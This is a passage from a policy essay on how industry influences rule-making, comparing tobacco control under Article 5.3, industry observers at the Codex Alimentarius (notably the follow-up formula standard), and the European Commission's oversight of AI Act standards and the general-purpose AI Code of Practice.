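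There is better evidence that the industry can still change a legal text when it gets access to lawmakers. In Slovenia, 38 members of parliament proposed delaying plain cigarette packaging from 2020 to 2023. Documents released by the country's anti-corruption commission showed that they had copied lobbyists' justifications into the bill's explanatory notes. In Malaysia, a deputy health minister told parliament that industry lobbying had succeeded in removing a clause that would have banned sales to anyone born from 2007 onwards. These cases, both from Assunta's report, are good evidence of the problem Article 5.3 addresses, but they can't show how often the rule solves it.

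### Finance ministries and front groups

Health ministries don't make tobacco policy alone. A finance ministry sets the tax, customs officers pursue smugglers and a trade ministry negotiates agreements that can limit what the health ministry may do. According to Fooks and colleagues, measures governments adopted because of the treaty often covered only health officials. In 2010, for example, Latvia barred the industry from its committee on restricting smoking, while someone with links to Philip Morris reportedly worked on tax policy at the finance ministry.

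Interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, which had all adopted measures under Article 5.3, help to explain why. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) drew on 115 interviews with officials, health advocates and others. Officials outside the health ministries generally accepted that tobacco sales conflict with public health, but few concluded that they should keep their distance from the companies, and many knew little about the rules. A trade official in Uganda acknowledged the conflict of interest but said that "you have to support the economy".

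Supporters of Article 5.3 reply that the guidelines already apply to every branch of government, so the fault is in how countries carry them out. Legislation alone may not fix this. Uganda wrote Article 5.3 into its Tobacco Control Act, but in April 2025 its parliament's finance committee still invited British American Tobacco's local company and several industry allies to comment on tobacco taxes. The guidelines also have gaps. Fooks and colleagues point out that they don't explicitly cover trade agreements, or laws that require officials to consult affected businesses and estimate the cost of new rules. A tobacco company can use such a consultation to get around restrictions on private meetings.

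Companies can also get around the rules through front groups, for example by paying a research institute or retailers' association to make their case when they can't attend a meeting. In the 2017 study, 30 countries had laws, rules or practices for refusing the industry's help with tobacco policy, but only four explicitly extended them to third parties. Registers of lobbyists would make such links easier to find, but Assunta counted only 14 countries with one.

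Widening the ban could also silence people who have a real stake in the policy. A tobacco farmers' union, for example, may take a company's money and still speak sincerely for its members, though admitting it could give the company a voice. Requiring groups to disclose their funding is a more modest answer, since officials could hear the farmers and know who paid for the submission.

### What regulators lose when companies leave the room

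An Ethiopian revenue and customs official told Ralston and colleagues that the government and the private sector, including tobacco companies, share an interest in preventing illegal trade. This argument has some merit, because companies know their own supply chains, and a customs service that refuses to talk to them may take longer to trace a smuggled shipment.

The guidelines allow contact with the tobacco industry where regulators strictly need it. They also let governments require companies to share what they know in regular reports, with penalties for false answers, rather than give them a role in making policy in return for the information. Regulators need the companies even less where public laboratories can do the work, as WHO's TobLabNet has done with tests of cigarette smoke.

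But the information officials need from the industry isn't always reliable. Norway's finance ministry has used the industry's information on illegal cigarettes when setting tobacco taxes, despite doubts about its accuracy. Companies have an obvious reason to report widespread smuggling if high estimates discourage tax rises. The ministry needs its own survey to check the companies' figures, and once it has one, it needs those figures less.

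The objection is stronger when regulators don't know what to ask for. A government can order a company to report the tar reading of every brand, but the reports won't show that smokers cover the filter holes unless someone thinks to ask about them. Rival companies exposed this flaw in the Barclay cigarette because they had the expertise and a commercial reason to look. Under Article 5.3, regulators can still hear such a complaint from a rival in public and on the record. To find such flaws without waiting for a complaint, they need staff or independent laboratories that know the product well enough.

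## The case for governments deciding while industry observes: Codex Alimentarius

Food companies can attend the meetings where governments agree on international food standards, and can argue for changes to the drafts, but cannot vote. The Codex Alimentarius, Latin for "food code", is a collection of standards on matters such as additives, pesticide residues, labels and baby food. Two United Nations agencies, WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write it. The Commission has 189 members (188 countries and the EU) and aims to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade.

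Codex standards are voluntary, but the trade rules that push governments towards ISO and IEC standards apply to them too, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures refers to Codex by name. Codex describes its standards as a minimum, but for a government that fears a trade complaint they can work more like a maximum. Thow, Jones and colleagues (2020) report in *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* that mandatory front-of-pack labels in Chile, Thailand, Ecuador and Peru have all been discussed at the World Trade Organization. Such complaints rarely become formal disputes, but the threat can be enough to delay or weaken a rule. Many poorer countries copy Codex texts into national law.

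### The defence of Codex

An official who votes at Codex answers to a government, which has to think about parents and patients as well as manufacturers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's short answer for the public, *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, states that observers offer views and technical knowledge, while members' delegations take the final decisions. At ISO, by contrast, many of the voting national standards bodies are private organisations.

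Observers also attend under the name of the organisation they represent. When the International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), the trade association for makers of baby formula, asks for a change, the other participants know whose interests are at stake. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Observers* counts 246 observers, 171 of them non-governmental organisations, and argues that Codex would have little authority if it did not welcome their contributions. FAO and WHO decide which non-governmental organisations to admit, on the advice of the Commission's executive committee.

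Codex publishes lists of the people who attend its meetings, usually with their employers, so outsiders can count how many work for industry, which they can't do for JTC 21. But the lists have gaps. At one session of the nutrition committee, the list gave no employer for 11 members of Viet Nam's delegation. An internet search identified five of them as industry staff, which brought the industry total to 12 of the delegation's 21 members.

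Defenders can also point out that Codex gets much of its scientific advice from separate expert panels, whose members must declare their interests.

Barring observers from voting limits industry's influence less than it seems to, because Codex committees seldom vote. The chair looks for consensus, and delegations vote only when they can't reach it. An observer who persuades a few delegations to hold out may achieve as much as a member could.

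### Eight steps from proposal to standard

The Commission's procedural manual divides the work into eight steps.

1. The Commission decides to develop a standard and chooses a committee to do it.
2. The secretariat arranges for a first draft.
3. Governments and observers comment on the draft.
4. The committee discusses the comments and amends the text.
5. The Commission decides whether to accept it as a draft standard.
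6. Governments and observers comment again.
7. The committee discusses the new comments.
8. The Commission adopts the standard.

If there is enough agreement, the Commission can skip steps 6 and 7.

Observers can make their case at every stage, including the first draft. For milk products, the manual names an industry body, the International Dairy Federation, at step 2. Leprêtre (2025) reports that New Zealand and the United States have proposed a paper on whether that reference is still relevant.

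Much of the detailed work takes place between sessions in electronic working groups, where governments and observers exchange comments on drafts. In 2017 the group on front-of-pack labelling had 44 member countries and 20 observers. Fourteen of the observers represented the food industry and four consumers or public health. Costa Rica chaired the group with New Zealand, so governments were in charge of the drafting, but voting rights make little difference while participants are still suggesting wording.

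Company employees can also attend as members of national delegations instead of as observers. Codex lets each country choose its own delegates, according to Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*. Codex does not seem to have a general rule requiring delegates to declare their interests, or to leave the room when the committee discusses their employer's product. In May 2019 nine people from Coca-Cola attended the labelling committee, five of them in the delegations of Australia, Mexico, India, Argentina and Chile.

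Chile is a surprising name on that list because it had already put stop-sign warnings on foods high in sugar, salt or fat, which much of the industry disliked. Boatwright and colleagues count it among the countries that argued for public health, so having a Coca-Cola employee on the delegation evidently didn't turn Chile against warnings.

### New Zealand's rules for industry advisers

Some countries have their own rules. The New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' *Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024) allows only officials to be delegates. People from companies or consumer groups can join as advisers, but must first apply, give information about their interests and sign a statement accepting the conditions. Advisers pay their own expenses, may not vote, and may speak to the meeting only if the head of the delegation asks them to.

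The head of delegation must also consider whether written comments would be enough, and how many advisers are needed to represent the affected groups in a balanced way. Both questions are sensible, and a standards committee could easily adopt them. However, the rules don't require advisers to stay out of discussions about their employer's product, and making advisers pay their own expenses favours those with a travel budget.

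The larger difficulty is that everyone on the delegation, officials included, has a duty to promote New Zealand's interests. New Zealand is one of the world's largest dairy exporters, so on dairy products the government may want much the same thing as the companies, and no rule about who speaks will change that. When the nutrition committee debated the maximum protein content of formula, New Zealand and the International Dairy Federation both defended a higher limit.

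### Separating the science from the decision

For additives and pesticides, Codex separates the people who assess a risk from the people who decide what to do about it. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) assess the risks. FAO and WHO choose the experts, who serve as individuals and must declare their interests. The organisers can keep an expert with a conflict out of all or part of the work. Committees of government delegates then use the panels' findings to propose limits, and the Commission adopts them.

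Suppose rats show no harm from a pesticide at a daily dose of 100 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 100 gives an acceptable daily intake of 1 mg per kilogram, or 60 mg for an adult who weighs 60 kg. The panel also looks at field trials to see how much pesticide stays on a crop when farmers use it as directed. It then recommends a residue limit and checks whether people's diets would keep them below the acceptable intake.

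A pesticide company that persuades a delegation can't change the 60 mg. Governments can, however, reject a limit for reasons unrelated to toxicology. In 2012 the Commission adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by only 69 votes to 67, even though JECFA had found a safe level of intake.

The separation between industry and the expert reviewers is incomplete, because companies supply much of the evidence. JMPR relies heavily on manufacturers' own safety studies, many of them unpublished, so even an expert with no ties to industry has to judge a file that the manufacturer put together.

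The best-known dispute about the panels' independence concerns the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2015 WHO's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 JMPR held a special meeting and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. The Guardian then reported that the meeting's chair and co-chair both held positions in the International Life Sciences Institute or one of its branches. In 2012 the institute, a research organisation with industry funding, had received $500,000 from Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, and $528,500 from a pesticide trade association. The chair said that his posts were unpaid.

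WHO explained that the two bodies had answered different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, and JMPR asks how likely it is to do so at the amounts people eat, so both conclusions could be right. According to JMPR's report, all the experts had completed declarations of interest and the organisers had found no conflicts.

The first reply is good and has some outside support, because the EU's food safety agency had also found glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer. Nobody has shown that the two scientists' positions changed the result. The second reply is weaker, because critics objected to how the scientists' interests were judged, not to a missing declaration. They thought that a leading post in an industry-funded organisation should count as a conflict, whether or not it was paid. How well a declaration of interests protects the work therefore depends on the judgment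 of the people who review it.

Codex separates science from politics less strictly in nutrition. FAO and WHO can convene independent experts, but governments can also bring in evidence from elsewhere. When the nutrition committee revised its standard for follow-up formula, it considered recommendations from an outside expert group. Nestlé, Danone, Mead Johnson, Abbott and other formula makers had helped to fund the group's report, though the report's disclosure statement listed no conflicts of interest.

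### Who attends, and what they say about influence

Boatwright and colleagues studied how the labelling committee wrote its guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels. They counted the participants listed in the committee's meeting reports from 2016 to 2023 and analysed the arguments in 60 documents. The table compares their figures for national delegations with those for the nutrition committee, which is responsible for baby formula.

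| Share of national delegates | Labelling committee, 2016–2023 | Nutrition committee, 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries other than health | 59.8% | 37.2% |
| Industry | 16.1% | 28.5% |
| Health ministries | 13.5% | 21.9% |
| Civil society | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Others | 9.4% | 11.3% |

Industry had a much larger share of the observers. It had a clear majority at the labelling committee, although Boatwright and colleagues give its share as 84.2 per cent in their abstract and 63.1 per cent in their results. The lower figure is a share of all observers, including intergovernmental organisations. Leaving these out would raise it to about 87 per cent, so most of the gap may come from who was counted as an observer. At the nutrition committee, industry made up 70.8 per cent of observers.

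Industry's share of some delegations was far above the average. Costa Rica, Mozambique and Malaysia were each represented only by industry at the labelling committee at some point, and Costa Rica was also chairing the working group. Across the nutrition committee's sessions from 2009 to 2019, people from companies and business associations made up an average of 73 per cent of France's delegation and 68 per cent of Germany's. Nestlé staff sat with the Swiss, German, Kenyan, New Zealand and Australian delegations, and the company also belonged to all 22 associations that make up ISDI.

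Poorer countries were often absent. On average, only three of the 61 countries at a labelling meeting were low-income. A trust fund is supposed to help them attend, but in its first 12 years it raised $18 million of the $40 million it sought.

The labelling guidelines show how hard it is to infer influence on the text from such numbers. The main dispute was over warnings such as "high in sugar". Food manufacturers called them alarmist and preferred labels that also showed a product's good points, while consumer groups wanted simple warnings. Twelve countries supported including warnings and 14, counting the EU, did not. The final guidelines left the question open. This suited companies that had asked for broad principles, but it also let countries like Chile keep their stop-sign warning labels.

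Industry also wanted the guidelines to exempt products that already had their own Codex standards, and the committee exempted infant formula and follow-up formula. But the International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against formula marketing, had also asked for formula to be left out, because it feared that companies would use a favourable label to promote their products.

Boatwright and colleagues conclude that rich countries, non-health ministries and corporations had a disproportionate influence on the guidelines. Their counts show that these groups participated disproportionately, but their evidence of influence is less convincing. They acknowledge that the link between their findings and the final text may seem unclear, partly because the committee's reports often don't record who argued for what.

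They do have a good example of how an agenda can keep people away. In 2016 the committee discussed front-of-pack labels under the heading "Other Business and Future Work". A consumer organisation complained that many governments' nutrition specialists had not attended because nothing on the agenda seemed relevant to them.

Interviews can reveal some of what happens outside the meetings. For *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling*, Thow, Jones and colleagues (2019) interviewed 28 people who knew the labelling work, including UN staff, national officials, academics and campaigners. All those with a public-health role thought industry had a strong influence. They described industry lobbying national governments, often trade and industry ministries, and said company experts tended to understand the consequences of a Codex text better than officials did. The officials who managed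 their countries' Codex work disagreed, and said industry representatives on delegations did not influence decisions.

Neither group is neutral. Officials have a reason to deny that companies influence them, and health campaigners may blame lobbying for a defeat when other governments simply disagreed. Thow and colleagues also invited industry representatives to take part, but all of them declined or didn't reply. Two of the public-health interviewees noticed committees trying to listen to non-governmental groups because industry outnumbered those groups.

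### What industry asked for in the follow-up formula standard

A better test of influence is to compare what companies asked for with what the standard contains. One example is the standard for follow-up formula, a milk-based drink for children over six months. In 2010 New Zealand proposed revising the 1987 standard, and the Commission adopted the new version on 28 November 2023. It has one part for older infants (six to 12 months) and another for young children (one to three years).

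The table compares the main requests from industry observers with the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023). Most of these requests also had support from some governments.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the term "cross-promotion" | Adopted, but labels may not refer to infant formula |
| Avoid rules on a label's text, images and colours | Refused |
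| Leave out WHO policies and resolutions | Partly adopted: only the preamble mentions them |
| Keep a higher protein maximum for older infants | Refused: 3.0 g per 100 kcal, down from 5.5 g |
| Drop the need for clinical evidence for low-protein formula | Refused |
| Allow added sucrose and fructose for young children | Refused, though the wording is "should not" |
| Allow up to 14 g of carbohydrate per 100 kcal for young children | Partly adopted: the limit is 12.5 g, but national authorities may allow 14 g in products with less protein |

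Industry lost several arguments about ingredients. Dairy suppliers wanted a higher maximum for protein, while some other manufacturers wanted lower levels. Research had also linked high protein intake in infancy to later obesity, and 11 countries and the EU preferred the 3.0 g limit. Dairy producers did better in the part for young children, which has no protein maximum.

Industry lost more clearly on sugar. ISDI and several exporting countries wanted to delete the sentence against adding sucrose and fructose to drinks for young children. The United States and some industry representatives also argued that "sweet taste" was subjective and impossible to enforce. WHO's representative and 11 governments pushed for limits, and the committee capped sugars other than lactose at 2.5 g per 100 kcal. At 4 kcal per gram, that is 10 per cent of the drink's energy, the same as WHO's general ceiling for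 free sugars. National authorities may halve the cap. The standard also prohibits adding ingredients to make the drink taste sweeter, although it permits vanilla flavouring.

The rules for babies under one are looser in one respect. Manufacturers may add sucrose or fructose to formula for this age group if it is "needed as a carbohydrate source", up to 20 per cent of available carbohydrates. At the maximum carbohydrate level of 14 g per 100 kcal, the limit is 2.8 g per 100 kcal.

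The companies' clearest success was on marketing. Cross-promotion means using one product to advertise another. An example is giving toddler milk nearly the same label as infant formula, which companies may not advertise in many countries. The committee had agreed to ban the practice by name. ISDI, the EU, the United States and others objected, and the labelling committee then advised that Codex had no clear definition of the term. In 2019 Australia suggested other wording, and 11 delegations that had supported the ban agreed to remove the term "in the spirit of compromise".

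Two of the countries that gave way, Burkina Faso and Mali, had only government officials on their delegations that year, so the change can't simply be blamed on industry advisers. Both had earlier condemned cross-promotion as a business strategy. The labelling committee's advice, Australia's proposal or an informal conversation at the meeting could have changed their minds.

Removing the term also had a limited effect, because labels for both products must still look clearly different from infant formula in their text, images and colours, and may not refer to it by numbers, statements or pictures. These rules are close to what campaigners wanted, and ISDI had called such wording too subjective. However, the standard doesn't explicitly forbid a shared brand name, so companies may still be able to use one to link their products.

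The Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) recorded unanimous support for adoption and reservations from six members. The United States objected to the sweetness rules and to part of the preamble. Costa Rica and Panama also had reservations about the preamble, which tells countries to take WHO's code on marketing breast-milk substitutes into account. The EU, Norway and Switzerland thought the maximum for vitamin A was too high. An observer who opposed the products altogether conceded that the world needed a standard for them because sales were growing.

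Reactions outside the meeting were more predictable. *Codex green-lights wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks for older babies*, from the campaigners at IBFAN, complained of ten frustrating years in an "industry dominated" committee. *Codex 2023* (2023), a statement from the British manufacturers' trade association BSNA, welcomed the standard. The manufacturers' approval is weak evidence that they got their way, since a company that sells in dozens of countries can gain from a single set of rules even if it dislikes some of them.

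The Philippine Food and Drug Administration has already drafted a circular to make the standard a technical regulation. In Europe, a trade association called for the EU to adopt it promptly, according to FoodNavigator's *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024). The EU had told the Codex Commission that the standard's vitamin A maximum for older infants was above the EU's legal limit, so adopting the standard in full would mean relaxing a European safety rule.

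## The case for public authorities drafting or approving standards

A government doesn't need a seat on a committee if it can refuse the committee's standard or write its own. Supporters of this approach doubt that committee rules will ever be enough to limit industry influence, because a company that loses one seat can often find another through a national delegation, a trade association or a consultant. They prefer to rely on a public authority that has no product to sell and has to answer for its decisions.

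In the EU, the European Commission decides whether an AI standard gains legal weight, and it can adopt common specifications where suitable standards are missing. It has relied on its power to approve standards for high-risk systems, but it appointed independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models.

### How the Commission checks AI standards

The European Commission explained in its reply to the European Ombudsman that its control begins with the request, which sets out what a standard must cover. The Commission then follows the drafting through seven officials who are observers at JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. They attend meetings and explain the law to the experts, but do not draft or vote.

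For many laws, outside consultants assess the finished standards. The Commission admits that standards under this system commonly had faults that led to rejection or further revision. It has decided to have its own staff assess the AI standards.

They use the consultants' checklist, which the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should fit the law without reinterpreting it, be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain reproducible tests. It should also set requirements for the product, not for the competence or resources of the company behind it. The last criterion is an awkward fit for a standard on quality management, because the AI Act itself regulates how providers organise that work.

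The checklist works better against vague clauses than against precise ones that happen to suit a particular firm. If the invented committee on CV-screening tools lets each developer choose its own mix of typed and scanned CVs, a reviewer should object because the clause allows an arbitrary choice. If the standard instead prescribes nine typed CVs for every scanned one, the test is clear and any laboratory can repeat it. That mix still favours Firm A, but a reviewer will notice only if she knows how many of the CVs employers receive are scanned.

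The Commission tried it out in February 2025, when about a dozen officials, some from its Joint Research Centre, reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They criticised the drafts' level of detail, scope, structure and fit with one another. The Commission considers the exercise useful to both sides, since the experts learned what it expected and its staff got practice. But it didn't identify any particular draft or clause in its summary, so outsiders can't tell which passages the committee rewrote as a result.

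The Commission also accepts that it "is not empowered to interfere" in a standard's technical content, as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and covers the legal requirements. If two tests would both satisfy the law, the committee chooses between them, even if one is much easier on the companies that proposed it.

The European Parliament or a member state can still formally object to a standard after it has been approved and the Commission has cited it. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

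### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Some members of JTC 21 wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, for this purpose. The European Commission found "foundational differences" between the Act and the ISO/IEC standard in what they mean by risk and what their management systems are for, and its *General FAQ* gives these differences as the reason it asked for a new standard.

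Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that by May 2024 the AI Office had indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully fit the Act. A project for a separate European standard, EN 18286, was approved in October 2024. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert.

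The table combines the main points of the two available comparisons of the standards. *EN 18286* (2026) is by Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, certification staff at BSI, the British standards body. *Compliance You Cannot Demonstrate Is Compliance You Do Not Have* (2026) is by Willy Tadema, an adviser at the Dutch interior ministry who also helps to draft European AI standards.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
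|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the organisation govern AI responsibly? | Does the provider ensure that each AI system complies with the AI Act? |
| Risk | Mainly risks to the organisation | Harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Design, testing and data | Process requirements, with controls the organisation selects | Binding requirements |
| Monitoring after sale | Review of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the AI system in use |
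| Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act | No equivalent | Covered |
| Strategy for complying with the AI Act | No equivalent | Required |

Whether a standard lets organisations choose among its requirements could matter a great deal in practice. An organisation that uses ISO/IEC 42001 goes through a list of controls and decides which ones it needs. It could decide, for example, that it doesn't need one of the controls on data, as long as it gives a written reason. Smith explains that a standard for the AI Act may not leave this sort of choice to the provider.

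Other rows in the table are weaker evidence about industry's influence on the international text. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for use worldwide, so nobody would expect it to cover incident reports to EU authorities. It also calls for organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, so it doesn't ignore harm to the public. BSI has a commercial reason to present the standards as different but complementary, because a client might then pay for two certificates, but Tadema draws much the same distinction and doesn't sell certificates.

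Much of the international approach survived. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for planning, management responsibility, documentation and several other organisational matters. The new material mostly concerns the individual AI system. An annex to EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and Tadema points out that the whole clause on developing AI systems corresponds to one much narrower subclause in the older standard.

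The text changed, and the order of events suggests that the Commission strongly influenced the change. Companies wanted a harmonised standard largely for the presumption of conformity, which depended on the Commission citing the standard. Once the AI Office had signalled that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't adequate, there was little point in adopting it unchanged. But other members of JTC 21 had also resisted, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC's consumer experts with contributing from the beginning and pushing for clear requirements.

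The law also made the Commission's job easier, because Article 17 lists what a quality management system must contain, including incident reporting and communication with authorities. Officials could check ISO/IEC 42001 against that list and point to the gaps.

They will find this harder where the law is less specific. The draft standard on risk management, like EN 18286, covers harm to people, not risks to the organisation. But it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. Firm A might then accept a 9 per cent error rate on scanned CVs, as long as it can defend its criteria. An official who thinks this is too lenient cannot cite a figure from the AI Act to challenge it.

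### When the Commission may write the text itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies reject its request for a harmonised standard, miss the deadline, deliver something that doesn't match the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It can't do so if it has already cited a suitable standard or expects to cite one within a reasonable period. It must consult an advisory forum, which includes companies, civil society, academics, CEN and CENELEC. A committee of member states also votes on the text. Following common specifications gives a company the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard.

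JTC 21 missed its deadline of 31 August 2025, so the Commission arguably had grounds to start. But it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so. It valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and other groups, and thought guidance could fill the gaps left by the delay. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

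The urgency has since eased. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the AI Act and confirmed the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. This gives JTC 21 more time, and it would also give officials more time if they wanted to draft something themselves.

Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, think the Commission should routinely take over some of the drafting, not only when a committee fails. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their "twin track" proposal. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep writing standards that mainly make products work together or provide minimum health and safety protection. The Commission would preside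 over common specifications where a product affects many groups of people whose interests conflict with the provider's, or where protecting those people is politically contested.

Yeung and Shaw argue that the present system works well for technical questions but was never suited to deciding how much protection people's rights deserve. When a committee has to make that decision, well-resourced companies can push for wording that suits them, with little public scrutiny. Yeung and Shaw want the decision made through an open public process, under an institution that people can hold to account.

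Some standards would be easy to sort this way. A common file format for CVs belongs on the first track, and a rule about how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject belongs on the second. A formula for calculating the error rate is harder to place, because it looks like plain arithmetic but can affect which tools pass. Standards for the most capable models would be harder still. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon concerns minimum safety, which suggests the first track, but how much risk to accept is a political question. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for choosing a track and the procedures for the second.

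Some trade and safety bodies are wary of common specifications in general. In *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) says the EU should use them only in well-defined exceptional cases. KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety standards, published a critical assessment of them in October 2024, as it notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*.

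The Swedish board also wants clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy when the Commission drafts a specification. Yeung and Shaw would presumably agree, because common specifications written in private by officials and a few consultants would do little for the people Yeung and Shaw want to bring into the process.

### How independent experts wrote the Code of Practice

The EU has tried something close to public drafting for general-purpose AI models. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs in four working groups wrote the Code of Practice between autumn 2024 and July 2025. The Commission's AI Office organised the work and required them to have no financial or other interest that could compromise their independence. Around 1,000 participants, including companies, could comment on the drafts, but the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to change.

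In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, criticised the developers' separate workshops with the chairs as privileged access, since most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The workshops can reasonably be defended because the code imposes duties on developers, including testing for dangers that outsiders may never have seen, and the chairs needed to know what was feasible. But the chairs could have heard the same evidence with other experts present, or published a detailed record of what the companies asked for.

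The safety chapter changed noticeably along the way. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six types of systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- automated AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, in March 2025, four risk categories remained on the compulsory list. Discrimination had moved to a list of risks for developers to consider, and automated AI research was no longer a compulsory category of its own. The final code kept the same four but also requires developers to follow a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

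Civil-society groups saw the change as a retreat, and developers had less to do under the shorter list. But there was also a legal argument for it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems, such as Firm A's tool, can also discriminate against people. To show that lobbying caused the change, someone would have to compare the developers' comments with the chairs' reasons for each change.

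OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, though Google warned that it and the AI Act could slow down AI in Europe. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's refusal shows that the code didn't give the industry everything it wanted, but most large developers evidently found it tolerable. A well-judged code would be about as likely to get this response as a weak one.

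Signing the code is voluntary, and a company gains less from it than from following a harmonised standard. The Commission explains in its FAQ that, of these tools, only harmonised standards offer the presumption of conformity. A developer that dislikes the code can decline to sign and show another way that it meets its obligations.

Independent drafting also left much of the detail to be settled later. Commitment 8 of the code requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret these measures and includes a detailed checklist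 for the first. Companies that failed to change the code may get another chance to influence what it requires when officials or consultants interpret it.

### The Commission's plan for a new Standardisation Regulation

The Commission now wants to change the rules for all European standards. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) summarises the proposal the Commission published in October. The proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests, and clarify that common specifications are a "targeted fallback measure". This is very different from the twin track, because the Commission would still wait for the standards bodies to fall short before drafting anything itself.

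The proposal would also make it easier to use technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, under certain conditions and safeguards. Other standards organisations could contribute to technical work when the need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while the full standard is unfinished.

The Commission expects all this to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. EN 18286 was already quicker, taking about three years and two months from the Commission's first request to adoption, and 21 months from the start of the project.

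The Commission's proposal would give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure that small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and would set new transparency and accountability requirements for those bodies. The European Ombudsman pressed the Commission on the same subject in November, after the proposal came out. Free repositories would give the public access to standards written to support EU law.

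These changes could work against each other, because better access to a committee is worth less if an important text is written elsewhere. For instance, the developers' own Frontier Model Forum has the expertise to write a specification for testing dangerous capabilities. Whether such a group's document could ever support EU law would depend on the final regulation's conditions and safeguards, which should cover who helped write the document as well as its technical quality.

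Early reactions were fairly favourable. Adach, writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction that could help open-source developers take part. The plans she lists include a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published in December with two other business organisations, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of smaller firms.

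The European Parliament and member governments still have to agree on the text, and both can change it. For now, the existing rules apply to JTC 21.

### Expertise, timing and lobbying

Critics of public drafting doubt that officials know enough. The Commission has made a version of this argument in defending industry's place in JTC 21. The workload would also be daunting. Tadema reports that nearly 400 experts contributed to EN 18286 and that the drafters processed more than 4,000 comments. If a dozen officials divided up the comments and spent 15 minutes on each, they would need about 1,000 hours in total, or about two working weeks apiece. For ten standards of that size, each official would spend around five months on comments, in addition to the time needed to write the standards.

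But this is an argument for hiring more people or bringing in outside experts, and the EU has done that before. It has common specifications for some medical devices, including tests for HIV and hepatitis, where a mistake can be fatal. For the Code of Practice, it brought in scientists who didn't work for the developers. The Commission also pays for independent expertise inside the standards system. Its StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts, roughly €8,000 each.

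Public experts can't easily replace what companies know about their unreleased products and undisclosed failures. A public drafter has to ask for that information, and a company can answer selectively. Committees have the same problem, since Firm A's engineer doesn't have to volunteer what she knows about two-column CVs. But a public drafter, unlike a committee, doesn't have to give her a say in the final wording.

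Timing is a harder problem for an authority that only reviews standards. The Commission fully reviewed the AI drafts 21 months after first requesting the standards and only six months before the August 2025 deadline. By then the committee had made many of its basic choices. Observers are useful because they can raise problems sooner. But officials who have advised a committee for two years may find it awkward to reject the result, and the Commission uses the same AI Office unit for both advice and review.

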